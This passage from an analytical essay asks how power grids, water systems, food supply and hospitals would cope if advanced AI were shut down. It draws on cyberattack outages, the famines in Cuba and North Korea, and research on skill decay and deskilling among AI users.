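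The estimates range from $0.82 trillion (82 million megawatt-hours at $10,000 each) to $3.69 trillion (246 million at $15,000 each). The midpoint is $2.26 trillion, or about 19% of what the US and the EU produce in three months, which is close to the percentage fall in British output in the spring of 2020.

The result depends mostly on the price per megawatt-hour. That price is roughly a hundred times what American customers pay for electricity, which is reasonable, since people lose far more in a blackout than their electricity bill. But it comes from estimates for outages of 8 to 16 hours. Over three months, households and firms would learn the timetable and move their most important work to the hours with power, so the later weeks might cost less. But backup fuel and spare parts would run out, which could raise the cost. Using a single price also assigns the same value to electricity for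 a shop sign as to electricity for a water pump.

The estimate is useful as an indication of scale, but it does not predict what would happen if people switched off AI. In the scenario, the blackouts begin because AI is running the grid badly, and the calculation does not include how much electricity people could deliver after taking back control of the grid.

### How close power is to the minimum

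The grid can tolerate an imbalance between supply and demand for only seconds. Its customers can go longer without power, from a few hours for someone at home on an electric breathing machine to a day or two for a family in freezing weather. The minimum supply they need is harder to state. As in Texas, meeting about 70% of demand can be too little if the same people bear all the cuts. If the cuts are rotated well, people might survive on much less, at least in mild weather.

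If only advanced AI were shut down, fallback capacity should be close to 100% on most grids today, because utilities use AI mostly for advice and the older automation would keep running. This is an inference from how utilities use AI. Nobody appears to have tested it by switching off the AI at a large utility. Nor does anyone appear to have measured what share of normal supply a modern grid could deliver if it also lost its control software, or how long its staff would need to increase that share.

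### AI in the waterworks

Water companies use AI to find leaks, predict which pipes will burst, forecast demand and run pumps when electricity is cheap. Some also let software set the flow through a plant or the dose of chemicals. There is less public evidence about AI in water systems than in the grid, partly because the water industry is so fragmented. The US has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve a few thousand people or fewer. Many of these small systems run on float switches, timers and visits from an operator.

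Dutch waterworks give a rough idea of what a plant loses without software that forecasts demand. About half of the country's systems already used such software to set production when Bakker and colleagues (2013) compared it, at five sites, with the older method of pumping when the tank runs low. With the software, plants used a few per cent less energy and produced slightly clearer water, but a plant without it still delivers drinkable water. The software is much simpler than today's AI, though companies now sell AI to do the same job.

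### Running a water plant by hand

A typical plant that takes water from a river adds a chemical that makes the dirt clump together, lets the clumps settle, filters the water and disinfects it with chlorine. Pumps then lift the water into tanks. An operator with valves, gauges and a small laboratory can run all of this by taking samples, adjusting the doses and washing the filters when they clog. Manual operation takes more people and attention, and mistakes are more likely when a storm suddenly muddies the river.

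Small utilities have switched to manual operation at short notice. In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran disabled a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, but the crew ran the station by hand and customers kept their water. Arkansas City, a Kansas town of about 12,000 people, ran its treatment plant by hand after a cyberattack in September 2024, also without an interruption. Both cases are encouraging, but the utilities were small and had staff who knew the equipment. They provide little evidence about a plant serving a million people where the newest operators have only ever watched a screen.

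Official guidance treats manual operation as a stopgap. CISA and its partners advise both water and power operators to practise it. If the instruments that continuously check the clarity or chlorine level of drinking water fail, federal rules allow a large plant to take samples by hand every four hours instead, but only for five working days, after which the instruments are supposed to be working again. A regulator could extend the limit in an emergency, but the rules don't provide for a plant that plans to run by hand for months.

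### Tanks, chemicals and power

American design standards recommend that a town without other reserves store about a day's normal water use. People need much less than that to survive. The Sphere standards, which aid agencies use in disasters, set a minimum of 15 litres per person per day for drinking, cooking and basic hygiene. An average American uses about 310 litres a day at home. The minimum is about 5% of that, so a one-day tank could last about 20 days.

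The tank would actually empty much sooner, because pipes leak. The network has to stay under pressure to keep dirty water from seeping in through cracks, but that pressure also forces water out. If leaks take 15% of normal supply and people need 5%, the tank lasts five days instead of 20. In an older network that loses half its water, it lasts less than two days. Residents can shorten this further by filling their bathtubs as soon as they hear the news. A town with enough trucks could stop the leaks by closing the network and delivering water by road.

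Chemicals last longer. The same standards call for space to store at least 30 days' supply, though plants do not always keep their stores full. After a month, a plant depends on factories, drivers and electricity elsewhere.

Electricity is the weakest point in the water supply. Without it, a plant can move water only by gravity, and backup generators typically have fuel for a few days at best. In February 2021, water plants across Texas lost power while burst pipes and dripping taps drained their tanks. Nearly half of Texans lost running water, for an average of 52 hours, according to the University of Houston survey. Texas has since required water utilities to plan how to maintain a minimum pressure during power cuts of more than 24 hours.

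### Jackson, Mississippi

A city can also lack the workers to run its water system while it still has power and automation. Jackson, Mississippi, had about 150,000 inhabitants in 2022 and got most of its water from one treatment plant. The main pumps had failed that summer, and the city had already told residents to boil their water. At the end of August, heavy rain and flooding changed the water entering the plant, and the plant could not keep up. Water pressure collapsed across the city, leaving many people unable to flush their toilets and firefighters unable to rely on the hydrants.

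Staffing was part of the problem. Mississippi requires plants of this kind to have an operator with its highest licence, Class A, which someone without a degree needs years of experience to earn. Jackson had far too few of these operators. The year before, it had agreed with the US Environmental Protection Agency to plan for proper staffing, but its operators were still working long hours and maintenance had fallen behind. Floods, broken pumps and decades of underinvestment also helped stop the plant, and nobody can say how much each cause mattered, but the shortage left the city with little ability to deal with the other problems.

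The state declared an emergency, took over the plant, installed a rented pump and borrowed operators from other utilities, including some in other states. Pressure returned in about a week, and officials lifted the boil-water notice in mid-September. Meanwhile, soldiers and volunteers handed out bottled water, and nobody is known to have died of thirst.

In the test's terms, Jackson's fallback capacity was too low, and the relearning time for a new Class A operator was years, while the buffer was days. The city recovered without relearning anything because it could borrow people who already had the skill, and trucks that ran on other cities' roads and fuel. Borrowing works for one city, or for ten, but if a shutdown of AI exposed the same shortage everywhere at once, each utility would need its own operators and none could lend them.

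For now, the danger from AI is indirect. A waterworks that installs AI can save money by employing fewer operators, and for years nothing will seem wrong. If the AI is switched off, the tanks, pumps and control software will keep working, but the supply of water will depend on how many people can still judge bad river water without AI.

### How close water is to the minimum

If the pipes are sound, most towns have enough stored water for about one day at normal use and perhaps several days with strict rationing. Stocks of treatment chemicals last around a month. The minimum supply is about 5% of normal household use if trucks deliver the water, and considerably more if it comes through the pipes, because the network has to stay under pressure and loses water through leaks.

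If advanced AI were shut down today, fallback capacity would probably be close to 100%, because ordinary controllers would keep running the pumps. The experience of small utilities that have switched to manual operation suggests that capacity can stay high even without some of those controllers, at least for days. There seem to be no published measurements for large cities of how much water a crew could treat by hand, how many operators that would take, or how quickly people who had never done it could learn.

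## Food and medicine without AI

The buffers in food supply and medical care vary widely. Grain keeps for years but milk for only days, and a patient can wait months for a hip replacement but only minutes for treatment of a cardiac arrest. Premise 3 could therefore hold for one stage of the food supply, or one kind of care, and fail for another.

### Food stocks

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the world's food reserves would last four to seven months. Stocks are smaller closer to the consumer. The table's figures for processing and distribution are rough.

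| Stage | What buys time | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growing | Grain and other reserves | 4 to 7 months worldwide |
| Processing | Raw materials and live animals | Days for milk, weeks for livestock, months for grain |
| Distribution | Goods in depots and shops | A few days for fresh food, longer for tins and frozen food |
| Households | Kitchen cupboards | About three days without cooking, in two thirds of British homes |

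The household figure comes from a 2025 government survey. It means a third of British homes could not last three days on food that needs no cooking. Some companies have begun to hold extra stock, but the UK government's *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024* (2024) notes that data on how much is lacking, and stockpiling does not work for food that spoils.

People could survive on much less food than they normally buy. Aid agencies plan for about 2,100 calories per person a day, while Britain's food supply provides about 3,400, some of which people throw away. The minimum supply needed is therefore roughly 60% of normal if everyone gets an equal share, and more if they don't.

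Distribution is the stage with the least time to spare, and in Britain it is very concentrated. Hungry Geographies' *Stockpile now* (2026) describes a report by the food policy professor Tim Lang, which says that 131 distribution centres supply 12,284 supermarkets. The National Audit Office's *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026) found that the government's database of critical infrastructure contained no food depots or factories in September 2026. Officials had an emergency plan for food but had never shown it to the companies that would have to carry it out, and they lacked the legal power to give those companies orders in a catastrophe.

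### What AI does in the food supply

On farms, AI mostly saves materials. John Deere says its sprayer, which uses cameras to recognise weeds, cuts herbicide use by more than half. Without it, a farmer can still spray the whole field. Losing milking robots would be more urgent because cows need milking every day, but the robots run largely on older automation.

Supermarkets rely on AI more heavily, especially for ordering. A large store has to decide every day how much to order of many thousands of products, and software uses past sales, holidays and the weather to predict what will sell. In 2017 the British chain Morrisons began using a machine-learning system for this in its 491 stores. The system's maker, Blue Yonder, reported up to 30% fewer gaps on the shelves and two to three days' less stock in the stores. If Morrisons had to switch the system off, staff could order from last week's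 sales, but some products would run out while others rotted. The stores would also start with less food than they had before they adopted AI, leaving a smaller buffer against shortages.

Highly automated warehouses are harder to run by hand. The online grocer Ocado packs its crates into a dense grid, and robots on top lift them out. People can't walk in and pick the orders, so such a warehouse could fill almost none if its control software stopped. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that software counts as advanced AI, so it's unclear whether a shutdown of advanced AI would stop the warehouse.

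### Back to pen and paper

Nobody seems to have tested what happens when a large food company switches off its AI. Hackers have several times deprived food companies of their ordinary ordering software as well as their AI, which is a harsher test.

United Natural Foods (UNFI), which supplies about 30,000 shops in North America, noticed intruders on 5 June 2025 and shut down its entire network the next evening. Some forklift drivers prepared shipments with pen and paper, according to Carrier Management (2025), and three days after the shutdown a Whole Foods in Manhattan had no ice cream, white bread or yogurt. Twin Cities Business' *The UNFI Debacle* reports that two grocers in Minnesota could get deliveries by repeating old orders, though these did not always match what they needed. Within a week UNFI was shipping from most of its distribution centres, and by 26 June it had restored its core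 systems (UNFI, 2025).

UNFI expected to lose $350 million to $400 million in sales, according to Progressive Grocer's *UNFI Revises Fiscal 2025 Outlook Following Cyberattack*. It normally sells about $600 million a week. If it lost all those sales in the first ten days, it still delivered more than half the usual value of goods in that period. If it lost them evenly over three weeks, it delivered about four fifths. Manual work also added about $20 million in costs through extra labour, spoiled food and general inefficiency, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack* (2025).

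The Japanese drinks and food company Asahi had to manage for much longer. Ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays, hit its systems on 29 September 2025. Asahi stopped brewing because it could not process orders, although the hackers did not reach the factories' production systems. Its factories restarted after about a week, and staff took orders by phone, fax and in person until electronic ordering returned on 2 and 3 December. The table combines figures from Asahi Group Holdings' *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Asahi Sales Drop Worsens as Cyber Hack Disruption Lingers* (2025).

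| Sales in Japan, against a year earlier | October | November | October to December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beer and other alcohol | Nearly 10% down | Over 20% down | Just under 20% down |
| Soft drinks | About 40% down | About 25% down | About 30% down |
| Food | Over 20% down | About 10% down | About 10% down |

In November an Asahi spokesperson told Bloomberg that shipments were at 10% of normal, The Star's *Japan cyberattack cripples Asahi operations, lifts rival brewers* (2025) reported. That figure is very hard to reconcile with the sales figures, which are probably the better guide. Asahi prioritized infant formula and baby food, according to Best (2025), while bars ran out of its less popular beers. Deliveries did not return to their usual speed until February 2026, and the company planned to resume shipping its full range only from April.

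These figures allow a rough check on the learning constant, which the earlier example assumed was 30 days. If Asahi's staff could eventually have shipped everything by hand, the rate at which sales recovered implies a constant of a little over two months for soft drinks and about six weeks for food. These estimates are crude because they use only two months of sales, and some of the improvement came from factories returning to full production. Beer sales got worse in November, when Asahi struggled to ship its year-end gift sets. Staff may get better at routine orders and still fall behind when the work becomes more complicated.

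Other attacks affected fresh food most. In November 2024, stores of the American chain Stop & Shop ran short of salads, peppers, avocados and milk (WBUR, 2024). In Britain in 2025, an attack on Co-op left shelves empty in some stores, and Marks & Spencer could not take online orders for more than six weeks (Fortune, 2025). None of these attacks is known to have left a population hungry.

One reason is that competitors still had working computers. Kirin and other brewers took over much of Asahi's trade, although two of them soon had to adjust their own shipments. In St Paul, a corner grocer with three other wholesalers did better than the big chains that depended on UNFI. If a government shut down all data centres, the rival wholesalers would have to work on paper too. If it stopped only advanced AI, every wholesaler would keep its ordinary ordering software and should do better than UNFI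 did in the first week of its outage. The National Audit Office found that British companies kept food available through recent crises mostly without government help, partly by switching suppliers. It also found that they had never faced a failure of the whole supply.

### Cuba and North Korea

Cuba and North Korea had to farm without much of their usual fuel and machinery after the cheap Soviet-bloc supplies they depended on dried up in the early 1990s. Cuba's oil imports roughly halved, and its economy shrank by about 35% between 1989 and 1993. Average food intake there fell from about 2,900 calories a day to under 1,900, below the level aid agencies plan for. Adults lost about five kilograms on average, and some 50,000 people developed a nerve disease, linked to poor diet, that damaged many sufferers' sight. Death rates among older people rose, but there was no famine.

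With little fuel and few spare parts for their tractors, Cubans went back to oxen. They had roughly 160,000 working oxen in 1990 and more than twice as many by the late 1990s. Many farm workers had never driven a team, so older farmers had to teach them. The animals needed training too, and an ox takes several years to reach full strength.

This was too slow to explain how Cubans got through 1993, the worst year. They lived on rations the state shared out fairly evenly and on food it could still import. Production began to recover after the government turned most state farms into cooperatives in 1993 and let farmers sell their surplus at market prices in 1994. Cuba therefore fits the reply quite well, since people survived the collapse first and did much of their relearning afterwards.

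Famine killed between 600,000 and a million people in North Korea in the 1990s, or 3% to 5% of the population, according to Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland in *Famine in North Korea* (2007). Other estimates range from a few hundred thousand to more than two million.

Farming skill explains little of why North Korea fared worse than Cuba. A larger share of North Koreans than Cubans already worked on the land, so North Korea should have done better if farming experience had decided the outcome. But it had worse land and weather, with about a third as much cropland per person, a short growing season and terrible floods in 1995. Cuba could also earn foreign currency from sugar and tourism, whereas North Korea had defaulted on its foreign debts and had little to sell. When China cut its grain exports in 1994, North Korea had few other sources of grain.

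The government then made things much worse. It restricted the private trade and travel that would have helped hungry people find food, and did not appeal for international aid until 1995. Haggard and Noland argue that once aid arrived, the government used it to replace some of its usual food imports instead of adding to them. Aid eventually fed as much as a third of the population, but it came too late for many. Cuba received far less food aid, so aid cannot be what saved it. With only two countries to compare, nobody can say exactly how much each cause mattered, but trade and politics seem to have mattered far more than knowing how to plough with an ox.

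### Harvests without industry

A shutdown of AI would leave farmers their tractors, diesel and fertiliser. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated what would happen if farmers lost those too, after a worldwide failure of electricity. They fitted a statistical model to maps of crop yields to estimate how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after accounting for climate and soil. In the model, they then cut those inputs to what would be left after the failure. In the scenario's first year, farmers still have diesel for their tractors, but no electric irrigation and only around a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides. From the second year on, they have draught animals and manure.

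| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

These figures are a reasonable upper bound on what farmers would lose by switching off AI, since the scenario takes away much more than AI. Moersdorf and colleagues expect the scenario's true losses to be larger than the figures, because their model leaves out seed supply and farmers' inexperience with older methods. An earlier study put those losses at 60%.

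If harvests fell by 48%, people could still get almost as many calories as they eat now by eating nearly everything that farmers could still grow. Cassidy and colleagues calculated in 2013 that only about 55% of the calories in the world's crops feed people directly, and most of the rest goes to animals and biofuel. But the losses would be uneven, reaching 75% in parts of Central Europe, so countries would have to move very large amounts of grain with much less transport. An AI shutdown would also threaten distribution long before it threatened the harvest, because shops would run out within days, while crops would stand in the fields for months.

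### How long patients can wait

Medicine has an even wider range of buffers than food.

| Kind of care | Example | How long people can wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent care | Cardiac arrest, stroke, heavy bleeding | Minutes to hours |
| Long-term treatment | Kidney dialysis | Days |
| Long-term treatment | Tablets for mild high blood pressure | Often months |
| Drug manufacture | Insulin | Two to three months, with normal stocks |

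People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin and usually die within days or weeks without it. But most have a few weeks' supply at home, and pharmacies, wholesalers and manufacturers hold more. Novo Nordisk, one of three companies that make nearly all the world's insulin, normally kept about seven weeks' supply in Britain. In 2018 it decided to raise this to sixteen weeks in case Brexit disrupted imports.

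If a shutdown stopped the insulin factories, their staff would therefore have two or three months to restart them. They would have to grow modified yeast or bacteria in tanks, purify the insulin these produce and fill the vials under sterile conditions. There is no public evidence that any of these steps depends on advanced AI today. Refrigerated insulin also keeps for two years or more, so a government could build up a year's supply for little more than the cost of buying it early and keeping it cold.

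Stocks of sterile fluids run out sooner, because the fluids are bulky and hospitals use so much of them. In September 2024 a hurricane flooded a Baxter factory in North Carolina that made about 60% of the intravenous fluids used in American hospitals. Baxter at first limited hospitals to 40% of their usual orders. Hospitals postponed operations and gave drinks instead of drips where they could, and regulators let in imports. Production did not return to normal until early 2025. Hospitals had to conserve fluids for months even though the factory's staff had lost none of their skills.

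A drug also has to reach the patient. Some pharmacies could not fill prescriptions during the attack on UNFI, which owns the supermarket chain Cub, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Empty shelves at grocery stores show food distribution network's vulnerability* (2025). Cub's pharmacies were working again within a week. Most customers could wait that long, but not someone who had just run out of insulin.

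### What AI does in hospitals

By mid-2025 American regulators had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. Doctors use most of these tools for advice and can work without them, but more slowly, so the consequences of switching them off depend on how long the patient can wait.

Breast screening can be delayed. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI picked out the scans that needed a second radiologist, which cut the number of readings by 44%. If clinics that had staffed for this lower workload lost the AI, their radiologists would have almost 80% more readings to do. Queues would grow and some women would be diagnosed late, but clinics could put the most urgent cases first.

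Stroke patients need treatment quickly because brain tissue dies by the minute. In 2025 NHS England said that every stroke centre in England was using AI to help read brain scans. Early results for one system suggested that the time between arriving at hospital and getting treatment fell from 140 minutes to 79. Doctors could still read the scans themselves after a shutdown, but if treatment took an hour longer again, more patients would die or never walk again.

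AI also writes up consultations, outlines tumours for radiotherapy and warns of infections. A few tools make a diagnosis on their own, such as one that checks the eyes of people with diabetes, but their patients can usually wait for a specialist. Doctors who have kept up their skills appear able to give every urgent treatment without AI. A hospital would treat fewer patients and make more mistakes, but it could keep working on the first day, which Ocado's warehouse might not be able to do.

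### Hospitals that lost their computers

On 14 May 2021, Ireland's public health service discovered ransomware and switched off all its computers to contain the attack, which left staff working on paper. Doctors across the country lost access to patient records, scans and laboratory systems. Emergency departments stayed open, with staff carrying results by hand, but in some areas the number of appointments fell by 80%. The health service sent some cancer patients to private hospitals for radiotherapy.

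The attackers handed over the key to unlock the files after six days, without payment. Restoring 99% of the applications still took until 21 September, more than four months after the attack. Investigators have not attributed any deaths to the attack, but nobody seems to have counted systematically.

The June 2024 cyberattack on Synnovis, which runs laboratories for several large hospitals and many family doctors in south-east London, removed a much smaller service. For weeks Synnovis could process only a fraction of its usual blood tests, and the two main hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. Surgeons and beds were still available, but operating without blood tests was often too dangerous.

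Hospitals also could not match blood to patients as quickly as usual. They relied more on type O, which is safer to give when there is no time for a full match, and the national blood service appealed for donors. In 2025 King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack, and that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed.

It is hard to generalise from a single death of this kind. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) used billing records from Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to study many attacks. An earlier version, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, describes 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021 that affected 163 hospitals. The study compared patients who were already in a hospital when it was attacked with patients in other hospitals in the same state. This is a good comparison because the patients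 in the attacked hospitals had chosen them before anybody knew about the attack.

In the first week of a ransomware attack, hospitals treated 17% to 24% fewer patients. Among patients already admitted, hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In the paper's earlier version, three to four in every hundred patients normally died, so this increase means about one more death per hundred.

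The earlier version estimated a 21% increase in deaths in its main comparison, which was only weak evidence of a real effect, and found no rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. But it also found larger increases in the most disruptive attacks, as one would expect if losing computers caused the deaths.

Patient numbers recovered within three weeks, and neighbouring hospitals took in most of the people who had gone elsewhere, with no measurable increase in deaths among their own patients. This help, like Jackson's borrowed water operators, was available only because the trouble was local. A shutdown of all data centres would affect every hospital that keeps its records in one. If a government stopped only advanced AI, hospitals would still have the electronic records and laboratory systems that the hackers cut off.

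### Staff who have never used paper

Working on paper is a skill. Fewer than 10% of American hospitals had even a basic electronic record system in 2008, but more than 80% had one by 2015. A nurse who qualified in 2016 may therefore never have worked with a paper chart.

The University of Vermont Medical Center lost access to its electronic records for almost a month after a cyberattack in October 2020. Many of its younger doctors had never written orders on paper, and older colleagues had to show them how. Staff bought walkie-talkies because the telephones were down too. Stephen Leffler, the hospital's president, told Congress in 2023 that the attack had been much harder than the pandemic.

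The hospital recovered partly because it still employed people who remembered the old paper system. In another twenty years, most of them will have retired. No study seems to have compared the speed or mistakes of staff who had used paper before with those of staff who had not, so nobody knows how much that experience helps. Hospitals could measure this in their regular drills by timing each group as they order a drug or find a test result. Staff new to paper would learn a simple form much faster than a doctor could relearn how to read a scan.

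### Why total output is a poor guide

Cuba lost about a third of its output in four years, but few of its people starved. A far smaller fall in world output could kill many more people. Insulin sales are roughly $20 billion a year, about 0.02% of world output, and around nine million people have type 1 diabetes. If insulin disappeared and nothing else changed, most of them would die within a few months, but the direct loss of sales would be too small to notice in the economic statistics.

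Hulten's rule doesn't work for a loss like this, because patients would pay everything they own for the last vial of insulin. American agencies value a life at $10 million, and at that value nine million deaths would be a loss of $90 trillion, most of a year's world output. The $10 million figure is too high for poorer countries, but even at a hundredth of it, the loss would be 45 times what the world spends on insulin.

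A government preparing for an AI shutdown should therefore rank industries by how many people would die, and how soon, if their products or services stopped, rather than by their sales or how much AI they use. The laboratory that matches blood for transfusions would rank well above the country's largest bank, and the laboratory's staff should be among the first to practise working without AI.

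## Whether people could still do the work

Staff can practise working without AI only if they know how to do the job or someone who does can teach them. People who say workers would have to "relearn" everything after a shutdown usually mix up four situations. The table describes them for an imaginary water plant where AI sets the dose of each treatment chemical.

| State of the skill | At the water plant | What a shutdown would require |
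| --- | --- | --- |
| In practice | Operators still set the doses themselves every week | More staff, but no new learning |
| Decayed | Operators set the doses until five years ago | Relearning |
| Never learned | The old operators have retired, and their successors have only watched the AI | Teachers, or very good manuals |
| Never done by people | The plant needs thousands of adjustments a second | A simpler way of treating water |

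Fallback capacity is high only where people still practise the skill. Where the skill has decayed or no one on staff ever learned it, the outcome depends on whether people can learn it before the buffer runs out. If no person could ever do the task, practice won't help, which is the fourth result of the earlier test.

Skill decay is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that the remedy is simple in principle, because people only need to get back the practice that AI took away. It adds that the loss is easy to detect because people do worse on tests they used to pass, but this holds only if someone still tests them.

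### How skills fade and come back

Psychologists usually measure skill decay by teaching people a task and testing them again after a gap. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 such results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that they found almost no loss within a day, but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more without practice. A loss that large would drop an average performer to roughly the 8th percentile of the group. However, the long-term figure is based on very little data, because only about 2% of the results came from gaps of more than a year, while half came from gaps of a week or less.

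*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) draws on much more data, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without practice, people lost half their gains from training after about 6.5 months when tests measured accuracy, and after about 13 months when they measured speed. A crew might therefore keep working quickly long after it has started to make mistakes, so its speed would be a misleading measure of its skill.

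Tatel and Ackerman included only skills with a physical component, such as suturing or typing. AI mostly takes over judgement, which may fade faster. In the 1998 data, people lost 1.15 standard deviations on mainly mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. But many of these experiments trained beginners. An operator with twenty years' experience may forget less, though there is little evidence for that. One meta-analysis found that practising beyond the point of competence moderately improved retention. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of this benefit, but 87% of the studies they reviewed did not record enough information to tell.

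People would immediately need some of the skills that fade. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in them.

Relearning is usually faster than learning for the first time. In 1906 the psychologist Edgar Swift reported that he had practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained in 11 days. If the water crew in the earlier example relearned that much faster, its learning constant would fall from 30 days to 6.6 and its relearning time from 12 days to less than three, well within the five-day buffer. One person's experience is weak evidence of how much faster relearning is, but other early experimenters also found that they relearned faster than they had learned.

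A recent experiment in surgery found the same for speed but not for quality. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, retested 25 medical students who had taken an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. After a year away, the students kept 76% of their gain in speed but only 60% of their gain in quality. When they tried again after a break of about five minutes, their speed returned to its level after the course, but their quality scores did not. The students had warmed up before the original tests but not before the first retest, which may account for some of the apparent decay.

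### Doctors who use AI every day

AI could also weaken the skills of people who continue to do the job. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The doctors used it for only some examinations.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years' experience.

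This is a before-and-after comparison, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. For example, the two groups of patients differed, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that detection may vary with the season. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes, among other objections, that two other measures did not fall significantly.

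Some of these objections are stronger than others. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas than women, which should have raised the detection rate. The fall in the average number of adenomas per examination narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, but at a fifth it was about as large as the main effect. However, doctors found just as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to explain if they had become worse at spotting disease.

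A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting harm. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
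| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group. They suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in their other examinations, and that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the effect may not outlast a shutdown, which would remove the AI altogether. But the Norwegian trial is not a strong test of dependence, because AI had not helped the experienced doctors, and some of the less experienced ones did only 14 to 25 examinations after losing it.

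Even if the Polish decline was entirely due to lost skill, the doctors still found adenomas in 79% as many patients as before. That would be a serious loss for the patients whose cancer they missed, but the doctors would still be far from unable to do the job. The effect of ten years with AI might be much larger, and nobody has measured it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better experiment, in which an employer introduces a tool to its teams in random order and periodically tests them without it. This would separate lost skill from changes in effort, in the cases people handle, or in other conditions over the same period.

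### People who never learned

People who start work with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, gave 52 software engineers a coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the others 67%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). The AI group did especially badly at finding errors in code, which is what people would most need to do if the AI were gone. *Brainrot* (2026) notes that the engineers with AI were not significantly more efficient, and that those who used it passively learned least.

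Larger experiments suggest that how well people work without AI afterwards depends on what they had asked it for. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the second, participants solved fraction problems with or without a chatbot for about ten minutes, then did three more problems without it. Those who had had access to the chatbot solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the rest. Participants who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints may partly reflect differences between the people themselves.

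Adults don't forget fractions in ten minutes, but the AI users did lose some practice and, it seems, some willingness to try. In the first experiment, they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group. Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same regardless of their answers. A water crew whose town was running out of water would try harder but would still lack the practice.

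*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm. In its randomised experiment, people who had used AI to diagnose a problem did no worse when they later answered questions about it unaided, and those with less education did slightly better. The chatbot in the fractions experiments already had the solution to every problem, so copying was unusually easy. Both results come from tests taken minutes after people used AI, so they are weak evidence of what happens over a career.

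Good results with AI are also a poor guide to what people can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with optional AI help and then without it. Their scores with AI overstated how well they later did alone. A company that used its current output to estimate what its staff could do without AI would likewise overestimate it.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that many firms stop hiring the juniors who would have become experts, because AI produces work that looks finished and managers conclude that they need fewer people. The paper presents no new data, but simple arithmetic shows how a workforce can lose a skill even if nobody forgets anything. If operators work for 30 years, their ages are evenly spread, and a plant stops teaching newcomers to work unaided, a third of its staff will lack the skill after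 ten years and all of them will after thirty.

### An accounting firm that dropped its software

Few employers have deliberately withdrawn a system that staff had relied on for years. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes one that did, an accounting services firm whose software tracked clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The software was ordinary automation rather than AI, and the accountants had used it for more than a decade when managers decided to discontinue it.

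The accountants then found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. iTnews' *AI and skillsets* reports that they could not complete the work without the software, and that this caused major problems for clients. They used temporary workarounds at first and gradually relearned the job.

The accountants' loss of skill was not visible until the software was gone. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the case, describes how reliance on automation makes both workers and their organisation complacent. People pay less attention to what the system is doing and stop checking its results, and neither they nor their managers may notice that they are losing the skill. If a manager had asked these accountants a month earlier whether they could cope without the software, they might well have believed, wrongly, that they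 could.

This is only one firm, and its accountants could learn from textbooks and colleagues elsewhere. Their clients could also wait for a corrected report, while patients and people without water cannot wait. But there are few other cases to study. *AI Debris* points out that journalists documented the bias of a recruiting tool Amazon abandoned, but that almost nothing is public about how the company's recruiters worked afterwards.

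### Norsk Hydro and its retired workers

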